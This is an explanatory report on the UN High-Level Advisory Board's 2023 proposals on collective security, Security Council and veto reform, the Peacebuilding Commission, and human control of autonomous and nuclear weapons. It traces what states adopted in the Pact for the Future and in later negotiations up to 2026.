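# The UN High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism on collective security and emerging technologies

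## The Board and its definition of collective security

In March 2022, UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed the twelve members of the High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism to advise states on reforming global governance. Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, and Stefan Löfven, a former prime minister of Sweden, co-chaired it. The Board published its report, *A Breakthrough for People and Planet*, on 18 April 2023. The report groups its proposals into six "shifts", of which the fifth concerns peace and the sixth concerns emerging risks such as artificial intelligence and biological weapons. Its security proposals use a wider definition of collective security, the arrangement in which states treat a threat to one as the concern of all and respond together.

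### Origins and documents

In September 2020, world leaders marked the UN's 75th anniversary with a declaration of twelve commitments, one of which was to promote peace, as the United Nations reported in *World Leaders Adopt Declaration Promising Safer, More Resilient World for Future Generations*. They also asked the Secretary-General for recommendations. Guterres responded in September 2021 with *Our Common Agenda*, a report on the future of international cooperation that the Board was to build on, according to UN Geneva's *UN advisory board charts fresh path to better global governance*. The Board had no decision-making power. Under its terms of reference, it was to identify where governance most needed improving and propose options, taking existing legal arrangements into account.

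Besides its two chairs, the Board included a former president of Slovenia (Danilo Türk), a senior minister of Singapore (Tharman Shanmugaratnam), a former head of the African Development Bank (Donald Kaberuka) and the president of the China Institute of International Studies (Xu Bu). The other six were Azza Karam of the multi-religious organization Religions for Peace, the economist Jayati Ghosh, the international relations scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter, the Kenyan writer Nanjala Nyabola, the Nepali climate activist Poonam Ghimire, and Ilona Szabó de Carvalho, founder of a Brazilian security think tank. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only China and the United States had nationals on the Board.

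The United Nations University, on its page *High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism* (2023), called the report independent and stated that the university's Centre for Policy Research had drafted it, working closely with Guterres's Executive Office. The Board also thanked that office among its donors and supporters.

Three months later, Guterres published his own proposals on security in the United Nations' *A New Agenda for Peace* (2023). The title recalls *An Agenda for Peace*, which one of his predecessors issued in 1992, when the end of the cold war had made the great powers unusually willing to cooperate. At the launch on 20 July, Guterres presented twelve sets of proposals in five areas and urged states to debate them before the Summit of the Future (Guterres, 2023, *Launching New Agenda for Peace Policy Brief*). States had agreed in 2022 to hold that summit and to adopt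 a Pact for the Future there. *Five Messages of 'A New Agenda for Peace'* (Landgren and Romita, 2023) quotes the states' condition that governments agree the text in advance and by consensus.

### The Security Council, the General Assembly and the veto

Under the Charter, the UN's founding treaty, the Security Council has primary responsibility for international peace and security. Ten of its fifteen members are elected for two-year terms. The other five, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, are permanent, and each can veto a substantive decision by voting against it. The Council can impose sanctions that bind every state and can authorize force. The General Assembly gives all 193 member states one vote each and may discuss almost anything, but its resolutions on peace and security are recommendations. Since April 2022, the Assembly's president has had to call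 a debate within ten working days of a veto, unless an emergency session on the matter is already under way. In 2023, Landgren and Romita thought it was still unclear whether this rule would change how the permanent members vote.

### What the Board wanted the term to cover

The Board asked the Summit of the Future to adopt a definition of collective security and listed what it should contain, but did not draft the wording. The list starts from Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, under which states must refrain from threatening or using force against one another's territory or independence. The Board added dangers that need not involve armies: the "triple planetary crisis" (climate change, loss of biodiversity and pollution), transnational organized crime, and deepening social and economic inequality. It then added technology, naming artificial intelligence and "cyberweaponry" as examples. Finally,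 the Board said the definition should make clear that collective security cannot be achieved unless states address the particular dangers facing women and girls.

The list is open-ended. Elsewhere in the report the Board named further threats, including pandemics, large movements of people, foreign interference, poor governance and backsliding on human rights. It also did not specify how unequal a society must become, or how much crime it must suffer, before other states should treat the problem as a threat to themselves.

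The Board based its wide definition on "mutually assured survival", a reversal of the cold-war doctrine of mutually assured destruction. Under that doctrine, each of two nuclear powers could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, so neither had reason to attack first. Mutually assured survival means that countries can feel safe only when all of them do, since many of today's dangers cross borders regardless of what any one army does. The Board conceded that this might seem a paradoxical request while military budgets were rising, but argued that the danger of the moment was the reason to make it. The analogy is imperfect because deterrence, where it worked, relied on each side's self-interest and needed little trust, whereas shared survival requires states to contribute to something they would enjoy anyway if others contributed.

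The Board described peace as a global public good. Nobody can be shut out of the benefits of a public good, such as clean air. These goods attract too little money because each beneficiary can wait for the rest to contribute, which economists call the problem of public goods. The Board concluded that states should invest far more in peace and gradually move spending away from their militaries. World military expenditure reached $2.24 trillion in 2022, according to the New Agenda.

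The Board concluded from the same premise that prevention should be "a universal obligation", which would apply to rich and stable countries as well as to fragile states and those already in conflict. States could turn this obligation into global commitments. The Board did not specify exactly what a stable country would have to do.

### The Charter's narrower gate

The Charter instead leaves it to the Security Council to determine, under Article 39, whether a threat to the peace exists. That finding allows sanctions and, as a last resort, force. The Charter does not define "threat to the peace", so the Council can already act on dangers that are not military when its members agree. In 2014 it declared the Ebola epidemic in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. The Charter's scheme is still narrower than the Board's definition, which would include a danger based on what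 kind it is. Under the Charter, a danger qualifies for enforcement only if nine of the Council's fifteen members vote that it does and no permanent member votes against.

A summit could not remove that requirement by adopting a definition, because the Pact for the Future is a General Assembly resolution and cannot amend the Charter. As Landgren and Romita point out, an amendment needs a two-thirds vote of the Assembly and then ratification by two-thirds of member states, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. A definition in the Pact could at most have influenced how the Council uses its discretion.

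### A drought and a cyberattack

A severe drought could ruin harvests for three seasons, lead herders to drive their cattle across a border onto farmland, and end in shooting. If no state had threatened or used force, Article 2(4) would not apply. The Security Council could act under Article 39 but might not. According to Landgren and Romita, it has dealt with climate change since 2007 and has considered climate effects in its mandates for Iraq, Somalia and South Sudan. In December 2021, however, Russia vetoed a general draft resolution on climate and security. The Board's definition would cover the drought even before any shooting started, as part of the planetary crisis.

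Calling climate change a security threat would have little legal effect, because the Security Council cannot sanction anyone for a drought and no army can repel one. In practice, the label could affect where money and staff go. The Board wanted UN peacebuilding mandates to include climate risks explicitly. Guterres noted that very little climate finance reaches countries in conflict, and recommended a new window in the UN's Peacebuilding Fund for riskier climate investments. He was also more careful than the Board about cause and effect, saying that climate shocks worsen the risk of instability, especially where conflict already exists.

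If malicious software shut down a country's hospitals for a week and patients died, the attacker might remain unknown for months. If a state was responsible, lawyers would argue over whether the harm amounted to a use of force under Article 2(4). States accept that the Charter applies in cyberspace, but Guterres acknowledged at the launch that how it applies remains unclear. If a criminal gang acted alone, Article 2(4) would not apply, because it binds only states. The Board's definition would cover the attack in both cases, even before the attacker was identified.

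The injured state would still gain no new right to strike back, because self-defence under the Charter requires an armed attack and a political definition of collective security does not change that test. The state would have a stronger claim to other governments' help in restoring the hospitals and tracing the intrusion. The Board made separate proposals on courts and digital harms. In both cases, then, the wider definition affects prevention and assistance but hardly affects enforcement.

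### Dilution and interference

A term this broad may no longer help governments decide what to deal with first, since it covers inequality, crime and drought as well as tanks on the border. It may also lead to subjects being handled in the wrong forum. States negotiate climate and development in bodies where all of them can have a say, whereas calling something a security matter invites involvement by the Security Council, where five states hold vetoes.

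The Board answered the second worry by proposing that the General Assembly, the Human Rights Council and the Economic and Social Council debate climate and security alongside the Security Council. It gave much of the added work to the Peacebuilding Commission, an advisory body of states that supports countries in or coming out of conflict. Its answer on dilution was weaker. It argued that a definition limited to borders and military power misses too much of what now endangers people, which is a fair point about causes. But listing what makes people unsafe does not settle which of those dangers oblige other states to respond together, as a definition of collective security must.

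The fear of interference has a stronger legal basis. Article 2(7) of the Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except through enforcement measures that follow a Council finding under Article 39. That exception could grow as more domestic conditions count as threats to the peace. The Board listed inequality, poor governance and backsliding on human rights, all of which are largely domestic. Its best reply was that a duty on every state singles out none of them. But it also proposed giving the Peacebuilding Commission greater investigative and decision-making powers, which would hardly reassure a wary government.

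In the New Agenda, Guterres acknowledged that many perceive prevention as "a cloak for intervention", and that fear of intervention had at times kept governments from acting early on problems at home. He proposed national ownership, under which each government would draw up its own prevention strategy and the UN would help when asked. He added that his call to end all forms of violence was not a call to internationalize domestic issues.

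Guterres built the argument on trust, solidarity and universality. By trust he meant the expectation that states will keep their commitments, which he tied to applying the Charter consistently. Solidarity meant a collective duty to redress injustice and share burdens, including between rich and poor countries. Universality requires every state to meet the same Charter obligations, and he extended it to prevention because many governments saw the UN's existing peace work as selective. He acknowledged a limit to this reassurance, which is that the Security Council may still deem a situation a threat to international peace and take it up. National ownership also works badly where the government is the source of the danger.

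### Who influenced whom

Guterres acknowledged the Board in paragraph 38 of the New Agenda, writing that his proposals "take into consideration the recommendations" it had made. The sentence covers both his general vision and his twelve actions. The New Agenda also influenced the Board. In April 2023, before the New Agenda was published, the Board wrote that its plan for cooperation with regional organizations would "directly align" with it, and quoted investment in regional prevention as one of the New Agenda's priorities. Both documents expanded on *Our Common Agenda*, so the Board knew roughly what the New Agenda would contain.

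Paragraph 38 is good evidence that Guterres weighed the Board's advice, but it does not identify any recommendation that he adopted. None of his twelve actions asks states to adopt a new definition of collective security. He also received written submissions from 33 individual states, three groups of states, and ten regional and other organizations, as well as nearly a hundred from civil society. UN staff held more than a dozen internal consultations. Where the two documents agree, their common origin or the Executive Office's role in both may explain the similarity as well as borrowing would. A claim that the Board shaped a particular proposal needs more specific evidence, such as a distinctive mechanism that appears first in its report.

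### What states adopted

States adopted the United Nations' *The Pact for the Future* (2024) in New York on 22 September 2024. Its security chapter does not define collective security. In it, states expressed concern about "increasing and diverse threats" and singled out violations of the Charter and the growing risk of nuclear war. They took note of the New Agenda for Peace, which in diplomatic language signals neither approval nor disapproval, and did not mention the Board.

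Parts of the Board's list survive in different places. The security chapter includes cyberspace among the domains from which threats come. The treatment of organized crime is closest to what the Board wanted, since states agreed that it can pose a serious threat to international peace and security. They dealt with drought under development and the environment, and placed their main commitments on inequality under development. They also promised to address the root causes of conflict, partly by speeding up work on the UN's development goals. They replaced the universal obligation of prevention with a milder commitment to strengthen existing national prevention strategies and consider developing them where there are none, "on a voluntary basis and in accordance with national priorities".

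Some states objected to the Pact on grounds of non-interference, even though it had already left out the wide definition and made prevention strategies voluntary. According to the official record of the United Nations' *3rd plenary meeting* (2024), Russia, acting also for Belarus and Nicaragua, introduced an amendment that invoked Article 2(7). The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, moved that the Assembly take no action on it, and the motion carried by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, including China's. Venezuela, speaking also for Iran and Syria, complained that the Pact was selective about the Charter's principles and left out non-intervention. The Assembly then adopted the Pact without a vote. The motion was procedural, so the 143 votes for it were not a rejection of non-interference. Mexico defended the motion by saying that nobody had raised the amendment's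 text during the negotiations, though Venezuela replied that governments had raised its substance without success.

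## Reform of the Security Council and the UN's peace bodies

The Board called the Security Council "the highest profile example of failure in the multilateral system". It blamed the dominance of a few states and the rivalry between them, and warned that the Council could become irrelevant without reform. It therefore asked the Summit of the Future to announce a Charter review conference, where all UN members would meet to propose changes to the Charter, focusing mainly on the Council. It also wanted the General Assembly to take over when the Council fails to act, and called for a stronger Peacebuilding Commission and a new security agreement between the UN and regional organizations.

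### Who should sit on the Council

The Board offered states three principles for reform. Equity meant adding Council members from underrepresented regions, especially those with large and growing young populations, and giving regions in conflict more say. Legitimacy meant that a single state with a veto should not control the Council's decisions. Modernization meant taking up new subjects, adjusting to shifts in power and hearing from a wider range of people.

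The Board suggested that states explore giving seats to regions instead of named countries and lengthening the terms of elected members, but it said it was not proposing a specific composition for the Council. Both changes would require a Charter amendment, because Article 23 fixes elected terms at two years and bars a departing member from immediate re-election. The Board did not explain whether the holder of a regional seat would vote according to its neighbours' wishes or its own.

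States disagree most about the Council's composition. *UNGA President sees some progress towards UNSC reform* (Louis, 2026) sets out the main plans. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan, known as the G4, back one another for permanent seats and would enlarge the Council from 15 members to 25 or 26, with six new permanent seats. The African Union wants two permanent seats for Africa as well as elected ones. Uniting for Consensus, a group of about a dozen countries led by Italy and including Pakistan, would add only seats with longer, renewable terms. The Board's two options are closer to this plan than to the G4's, although it endorsed neither.

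In the New Agenda, Guterres also avoided the question of the Council's composition. He asked states to make urgent progress in the intergovernmental negotiations, the Assembly's talks on Council reform, which began in 2009. He proposed that Council members share the work on resolutions more evenly and consult host countries, regional organizations and troop contributors before setting or renewing a mandate. These changes are smaller than the Board's, but the Council could make them by itself, without ratification by any state.

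At the summit in September 2024, states agreed in the Pact for the Future to enlarge the Council and to redress the "historical injustice against Africa" as a priority. They promised to intensify talks on the future of the veto, including limits on its scope and use. They did not agree on the number of seats, whether any new seats should be permanent, or a deadline. They encouraged negotiators to work towards a consolidated model that would combine the rival plans.

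Two years later there was no such model. The African Group presented its own plan on 20 April 2026, and the G4 (2026) told the meeting that the talks had "crossed an important threshold". On 28 July, however, the Assembly carried the talks over to its next session by voice vote. According to *India decries UNSC reform held hostage by small group* (2026), by the Indian news agency IANS, India's ambassador compared the talks to a soul that has passed through seventeen cycles of birth and death with no liberation in sight. IANS blames Uniting for Consensus for a procedural deadlock in which the group will not accept a negotiating text without consensus, but delegates can hardly reach consensus without a text to negotiate.

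China defends the slower method. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Assembly on 22 October that hastily adopting a consolidated model would deepen the disputes, and that states must settle every part of the reform as one package. He also described rotating regional seats as fairer than enlarging the two existing categories, as Global Times reported in *UN Security Council reform should address over-representation of developed countries* (2026). One of the Board's options therefore has some support from a permanent member, though nothing indicates that China took it from the Board.

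The G4's foreign ministers, meeting on 22 September, said that most member states want more permanent and non-permanent seats. Yokota (2026), in *Can majority support alone bring about Security Council reform?*, points out that nobody has measured this support by a vote on an actual amendment. Two countries can favour new permanent seats but disagree about who should fill them and whether they should carry vetoes. A majority for expansion in general may therefore shrink once a draft specifies which countries would get seats.

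### Amending the Charter

Article 108 of the Charter requires ordinary amendments to pass the General Assembly by a two-thirds vote and then be ratified by two-thirds of UN members (129 of 193), including all five permanent members of the Security Council. A permanent member cannot veto an amendment in the Assembly, but it can block one by not ratifying it.

States have enlarged the Council by amending the Charter only once. In December 1963 the Assembly voted to increase it from eleven members to fifteen. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and the United Kingdom and the United States abstained, but all five permanent members ratified the change, which took effect on 31 August 1965. Ryan (2026), in *Reviewing the UN Charter*, suggests that the many new states that joined the UN through decolonization changed the great powers' calculation. The enlargement is an encouraging precedent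 for new elected seats but a weak one for limits on the veto, which the 1963 amendments did not change.

Article 109 provides for a conference to review the whole Charter. Two-thirds of the General Assembly and any nine members of the Security Council can call it. The veto does not apply, so nine of the Council's ten elected members could carry the Council vote even if all five permanent members opposed it. Each state has one vote at the conference, which can recommend changes by a two-thirds majority. Those changes then need the same ratification as an ordinary amendment, so any permanent member could still have blocked an amendment that came out of the Board's conference.

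Announcing a Charter review conference at the summit would not have been enough to convene it, since nine Security Council members would still have had to agree. In 1955, under a lower threshold that applied only that year, the General Assembly decided to hold such a conference "at an appropriate time", and the Council concurred over a Soviet vote against. States have still not held one 71 years later.

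Sceptics think a Charter review conference would raise hopes for reforms that the permanent members could then block. Ryan concedes that no procedure removes the requirement that all permanent members ratify amendments, but replies that Article 108 imposes the same requirement on piecemeal reform. Ryan thinks a conference would still be worth holding for its political effects, because it would make the permanent members answer other states in public and could produce declarations that need no ratification. This is a more modest case than many campaigners make. It also raises the question of why states need a conference to adopt declarations when the General Assembly can already do so.

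Some governments fear that a Charter review conference would reopen what states have agreed on human rights and gender equality. Heba Aly directs the Article 109 Coalition, a civil society network that campaigns for a review. In CIVICUS Lens' *A new world order is going to emerge* (2026), she replied that attempts in the Assembly to roll back norms on climate, gender and human rights had never won two-thirds of the votes, the majority that a Charter change requires. That is good evidence that a conference would not weaken these norms in the Charter itself. It is less reassuring about non-binding declarations, and governments bargaining over a whole Charter might accept provisions that they would vote down separately.

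States did not include a review conference in the Pact, and Guterres had not asked for one in the New Agenda. The idea still gained supporters after the summit. Brazil, India and South Africa called for a conference in November 2024. Haner (2026) reports in *Momentum, Finally, to Change the UN Charter* that Kazakhstan and The Gambia endorsed Article 109 in September 2025 and that Romania called for invoking it in mid-2026. In September 2026, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told the Assembly that the Charter was due for review.

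Haner also counts 148 countries that called for UN reform at the 2025 session, more than the 129 needed to call a conference. But a government that wants reform may not want a review conference. China says it opposes any alternative to the existing negotiations, which would seem to include such a conference. The G4 ministers, however, said in September 2026 that discussion "need not be confined" to those negotiations, according to Prokerala's *G4 ministers express 'strong concern' over failure of UNSC reforms process* (2026).

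### The veto and the General Assembly

The Board wanted greater limits on the veto and a way to stop individual states from blocking what a decisive majority favours, but it did not draft a limit. Article 27(3) of the Charter already limits the veto by requiring a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully. The rule does not cover sanctions or force, and Ryan notes that the Council rarely applies it. In the Pact, states promised to respect the rule. This required no amendment or conference, but it gave nobody the power to enforce the rule.

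Under the "Uniting for Peace" resolution, which the General Assembly adopted in November 1950 during the Korean War, states can turn to the Assembly when a veto or other disagreement among the permanent members keeps the Security Council from dealing with an apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression. Any nine Council members, or a majority of UN members, can then request an emergency special session, which must open within 24 hours. The Assembly can recommend collective measures, including armed force after a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, but its recommendations are not binding.

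Under a rule the General Assembly adopted in April 2022, a veto in the Security Council automatically triggers an Assembly debate. The state that cast the veto is first on the speakers' list but does not have to speak, and the Assembly does not have to decide anything. During Annalena Baerbock's year as Assembly president, which ended in September 2026, the Assembly debated a US veto over Gaza and a veto by China and Russia over the Strait of Hormuz. Louis reports that the three countries explained their votes and listened to other members' reactions. Baerbock considered this a step forward, but also blamed the permanent members' vetoes for the UN's failure to deal with current wars.

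The Board supported the 2022 rule and also proposed that if the Council "cannot or will not act" against a threat to international security, the matter should go immediately to the Assembly "for action". This would cover cases the 2022 rule misses, such as when Council members expect a veto and never put a draft to the vote. The Board did not specify who would decide that the Council had failed to act, or after how long. The referral itself could not give the Assembly the Council's power to impose binding sanctions.

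Guterres was more cautious. He asked the Council to promote "greater accountability of permanent members for the use of the veto", without describing a mechanism. He also recommended that the Assembly meet every year to propose peaceful settlements for situations that threaten friendly relations among nations, and noted that its role matters most when the Council is deadlocked. But he did not ask states to make referral automatic.

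### When a permanent member vetoes a resolution on its own invasion

On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, eleven members of the Security Council voted for a draft resolution demanding that Russia withdraw. China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained, and Russia vetoed the draft. Two days later the Council voted to call an emergency special session of the General Assembly. Russia voted against this too, but could not veto it because the vote was procedural. On 2 March the Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to demand that Russia withdraw, but the war continued.

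Enlarging the Council, adding regional seats or lengthening terms would not have changed this result. With 25 members, perhaps eighteen would have voted for the draft instead of eleven, which would have isolated Russia further, but one veto would still have defeated it. If new permanent members had received vetoes, more states could have blocked the draft.

The Board's referral rule would have saved only two days in this case, because nine Council members were willing to call the Assembly anyway. It would help more in a war where the aggressor has enough supporters on the Council to block a request for an Assembly session and a majority of UN members is slow to make one. The Assembly could still only make a recommendation. The 2022 rule did not yet exist, but a debate under it would have given Russia the first chance to speak and would not have required the Assembly to vote.

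A limit on the veto could have made a difference. If members had treated the February draft as a step towards peaceful settlement, Article 27(3) would have obliged Russia to abstain, though Russia would surely have disputed that reading. An amendment barring states from vetoing resolutions about their own use of force would have gone further, because the Council could then have imposed sanctions binding on every UN member, but Russia would first have had to ratify it. A permanent member might more readily promise to restrain its use of the veto, but it would have the strongest reason to break that promise when it was itself at war.

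A review conference could debate and recommend such an amendment, and Russia would have only one of 193 votes. The conference's value in this example would depend on whether public pressure could persuade all five permanent members to ratify a rule that any of them might one day need to break. Baerbock said in September 2026 that getting the five to agree to Council reform was "not really realistic".

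### The Peacebuilding Commission

The Board also proposed expanding the Peacebuilding Commission, so that the UN's response to non-military dangers would not have to wait for Council reform. The General Assembly and the Security Council jointly created the Commission in December 2005. It has 31 member states, including the Council's five permanent members, and acts by consensus. It advises, brings donors together and draws attention to countries that might return to war, but it has no power to issue binding orders.

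Under the Board's plan, the Peacebuilding Commission would deal with a wider range of risks, including climate change and the relationship between violent misogyny and violent extremism. Formal links with international lenders such as the World Bank would direct more money towards addressing the causes of conflict. The Commission would support "regional resilience councils" that work on prevention, and it would gain more power to investigate and make decisions. These changes could eventually turn it into a Peacebuilding Council.

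The General Assembly and the Security Council could upgrade the Peacebuilding Commission by resolution, without amending the UN Charter. The Assembly did something similar in 2006, when it replaced the Commission on Human Rights with the Human Rights Council. Only making the Peacebuilding Commission one of the UN's principal organs, like the Security Council, would require an amendment.

The new powers raise harder problems. As long as the Commission acts by consensus, any member can block a decision, so the permanent members would in effect keep their vetoes there. Its decisions also would not bind states as the Security Council's can. Investigators would normally need a government's permission to enter the country, and the Board did not say what should happen if the government refused. A country that now brings its problems to the Commission for advice and money might stay away if the Commission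 could investigate it. The Board could answer that if the Commission relies only on what governments choose to report, it will often learn of a conflict too late. Both concerns are reasonable, and the Board did not propose a way to reconcile them.

Guterres's version in the New Agenda avoids this difficulty by giving the Commission no coercive role. It would convene discussions on problems that fall between peace and development, and would mobilize political and financial support for countries' own prevention strategies. Regional organizations would take part formally, and the Security Council would seek the Commission's advice more regularly. Like the Board, Guterres wanted formal ties with international lenders. He left the details to a 2025 review of the UN's peacebuilding bodies.

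States followed Guterres's approach more closely than the Board's. In the Pact they agreed to strengthen the Commission as a place to share experience and raise support for national prevention efforts, and to build closer partnerships with international lenders. The Assembly and the Security Council concluded the 2025 review in November with matching resolutions that left the Commission an advisory body, without the status of a council or the investigative powers that the Board wanted.

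Guterres had also launched a reform programme called UN80 in March 2025, during a budget crisis in the UN's 80th anniversary year. It deals with costs, the thousands of tasks that states have assigned to the UN, and possible mergers of departments and agencies. UN80 can change how many staff work on peacebuilding and where they work, but it cannot alter the Council's membership or the veto. CIVICUS Lens complains that UN reform has so far focused on cutting spending instead of rebalancing power.

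### A Helsinki process for other regions

The Board's plan for regional organizations drew on the Helsinki process, in which 35 states from both sides of the cold war negotiated common commitments on security, economic cooperation and humanitarian questions. They signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975. The Act was not a treaty, but the signatories kept meeting to review how they were carrying it out, and the process grew into the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe.

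The Board wanted the Summit of the Future to commit states to an international conference to agree on similar arrangements between the UN and the major regional bodies. These would cover security, including fundamental freedoms and military transparency; the economy and sustainable development, including the environment and corruption; and humanitarian cooperation, including food and water. The Board hoped a standing framework would attract long-term investment in peace, to replace the money donors put together for each new crisis. Regions with weak institutions would receive support suited to their needs.

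The Board's proposal that regional bodies lead on prevention follows the principle of subsidiarity, under which the level closest to a problem should deal with it where possible. The Board did not propose to change Article 53 of the UN Charter, which bars regional organizations from taking enforcement action without the Security Council's authorization, so a veto could still deny them a mandate to use force.

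The Helsinki model may not suit the UN and regional bodies. In 1975 each side had something to trade, since the Soviet Union wanted recognition of Europe's post-war borders and Western governments wanted commitments on human rights. An equivalent bargain between the UN and a dozen regional bodies is not obvious, especially as some of them include governments that barely speak to one another. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which grew out of the Helsinki process, also had both Russia and Ukraine as members in 2022 and could not prevent the invasion. Still, the process gave hostile governments a reason to keep talking for decades, which is closer to what the Board wanted.

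In the Pact, states did not commit to the conference the Board proposed. They have done more about a narrower request in the New Agenda, where Guterres asked for guaranteed funding, including from UN members' compulsory contributions, for African-led peace operations that the Security Council authorizes. In December 2023 the Council agreed to consider such funding case by case, for up to three-quarters of an operation's annual budget. This did not guarantee funding, because the Council must approve each operation separately and any permanent member can veto it.

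## Human control of autonomous and nuclear weapons

The Board wanted states to regulate lethal autonomous weapons systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. It also suggested a worldwide ban on nuclear launches outside human control and called for setting a date to eliminate nuclear weapons. Guterres asked more specifically for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. States missed that deadline. In November 2026 they gave themselves until 2028 to write a text and left open whether it would be legally binding.

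### Definition and hard cases

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Autonomous weapons have no agreed legal definition, but in September 2026 the Convention's expert group settled on a working description. It covers a weapon combined with technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with possibly lethal effect, without a human operator intervening. It excludes attacks in which the people planning or carrying them out choose the specific target and the moment, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the official documents. The US military's definition also depends on the operator's role in choosing targets, not on how advanced the technology is,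 according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

Human control is harder to define. The expert group agreed that people must exercise control and judgment so that attacks comply with international humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians and limit how armed forces fight. Armed forces should keep autonomous weapons under a responsible chain of command and set appropriate limits on their targets, area, duration and scale of operation. They should also be able to switch the weapons off where feasible.

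A missile-defence system in automatic mode meets the description of an autonomous weapon. Its radar detects an incoming missile and the system fires within seconds, too fast for an operator to approve each shot. By 2015 at least thirty countries had defences with such a mode. Human control is still fairly strong, because the system protects a known place, fires at a narrow class of objects and has a crew who can turn it off. But it can still kill the wrong people. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries mistook a British and an American aircraft for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen.

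A drone that picks its own target in an area a person chose also meets the description, but it would not if the operator had selected a particular tank before launch. The operator's control depends on the limits placed on the drone's targets, search area and search time. If the drone hunts for tanks over empty desert for twenty minutes, the operator can largely predict what it will strike. If it searched a town for armed men all day, its software would have to distinguish fighters from civilians and people trying to surrender, and the operator could not foresee where it would strike.

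The description does not cover an officer who approves a machine's target list in seconds, because a person formally chooses each target. Yet the officer may have no time to check any of them. Conn (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, warns that such decision-support software may not qualify as an autonomous weapon but may still lead to many more civilian deaths. The expert group called for measures against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, but only for autonomous weapons. A treaty limited to the group's description would therefore cover the missile-defence crew but not the officer, even though the officer may exercise less judgment than the crew.

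### The two proposals of 2023

The High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism thought that states broadly agreed on keeping human control of autonomous weapons but that the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons was deadlocked. The Convention's parties decide by consensus, so a single objection stops a text. The Board suggested that the Summit of the Future could set a deadline for draft regulations within the Convention, after which the General Assembly would take up the issue. It did not propose a date or specify what the regulations should forbid or whether they should be binding.

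In the New Agenda, Guterres asked states to conclude a legally binding instrument by 2026. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and would regulate all other autonomous weapons. Combining this content and deadline with the Board's way around an objection in Geneva would have worked better than either proposal alone. The Board probably did not inspire Guterres's proposal, since he had called for a ban in 2018 and the Board itself cited his calls for action.

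The Arms Trade Treaty followed roughly the route the Board had in mind. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at the final negotiating conference in March 2013, and within a week the General Assembly adopted the treaty by 154 votes to 3. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is a less encouraging precedent, because it shows that changing the forum cannot make objectors join. The Assembly adopted it in 1996 after India had blocked it in Geneva, but it has never entered into force because several countries that must ratify it have not done so.

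### Is existing law enough?

Supporters of a treaty argue that the general rules of war do not settle how much judgment a commander may hand to a machine. The rules require armed forces to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid excessive harm. These duties fall on people and states, so nobody may be clearly responsible for an unforeseen mistake. Austria told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that without common rules, a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

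The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes humanitarian law, has the most specific proposals. In a working paper for the last expert session, the ICRC (2026) recommended banning autonomous weapons that target humans directly and restricting others to striking objects that are military by nature. Those weapons could strike a tank, for example, but not a bridge that an army is using. The ICRC also wants a ban on systems whose behaviour users cannot predict.

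Russia sees no convincing argument for new restrictions. It told the September meeting that humanitarian law already applies in full, that autonomous weapons can reduce harm to civilians, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. India did not want rules to stigmatize new technology or hinder legitimate research, and asked negotiators to consider that states face different security conditions.

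The United States made the fullest case for a non-binding text. In a working paper of 4 November 2026, it argued that states could revise such a text as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratifications. It also argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. But in September the US delegation had said that the group needed more time to work out how existing rules apply to these weapons. That uncertainty is a good reason to set out in writing how the rules apply, though a non-binding text could also do this.

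A treaty would also bind only the states that joined it, which matters most to countries with heavily armed neighbours. Japan therefore wants rules that the major military powers will accept. Members may also leave a treaty. Le Poidevin reported for Reuters in March 2026 that European countries had recently withdrawn from the landmine ban because of threats from Russia. However, the Convention's parties banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them, and 111 states had accepted that protocol by May 2026. Autonomous weapons are harder to ban pre-emptively because armies already value them.

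### The General Assembly and the expert group

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions, asking Guterres to collect states' views. A second resolution, adopted in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3 with 15 abstentions, led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025. The Assembly took up the subject without waiting for a deadline to pass in Geneva, but it did not start negotiations. In the Pact for the Future, states had agreed to press ahead urgently with the existing talks, but they set no deadline for them and no date for moving them to the Assembly.

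On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee, in which all member states sit, called on the Convention's parties to move to negotiations. The vote was 163 to 5 with 9 abstentions. The United States, which had supported the 2023 resolution, voted against, as did Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus. China abstained.

Meanwhile, in November 2023, the Convention's parties asked their expert group to draft elements of an instrument by consensus, without deciding in advance what kind of instrument. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft and revised it over thirty days of formal meetings. In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) later counted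 more than 70 states that held this view, including 66 parties to the Convention.

These numbers gave supporters little leverage. The GGE on LAWS's draft of 18 December, *Rolling text* (2025), stated that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a delegation could reopen any paragraph until the end. Austria said this happened in the final week, when a few delegations brought fundamental changes and the group deleted important paragraphs. In den Bosch had told Reuters in March that states would realistically miss Guterres's deadline.

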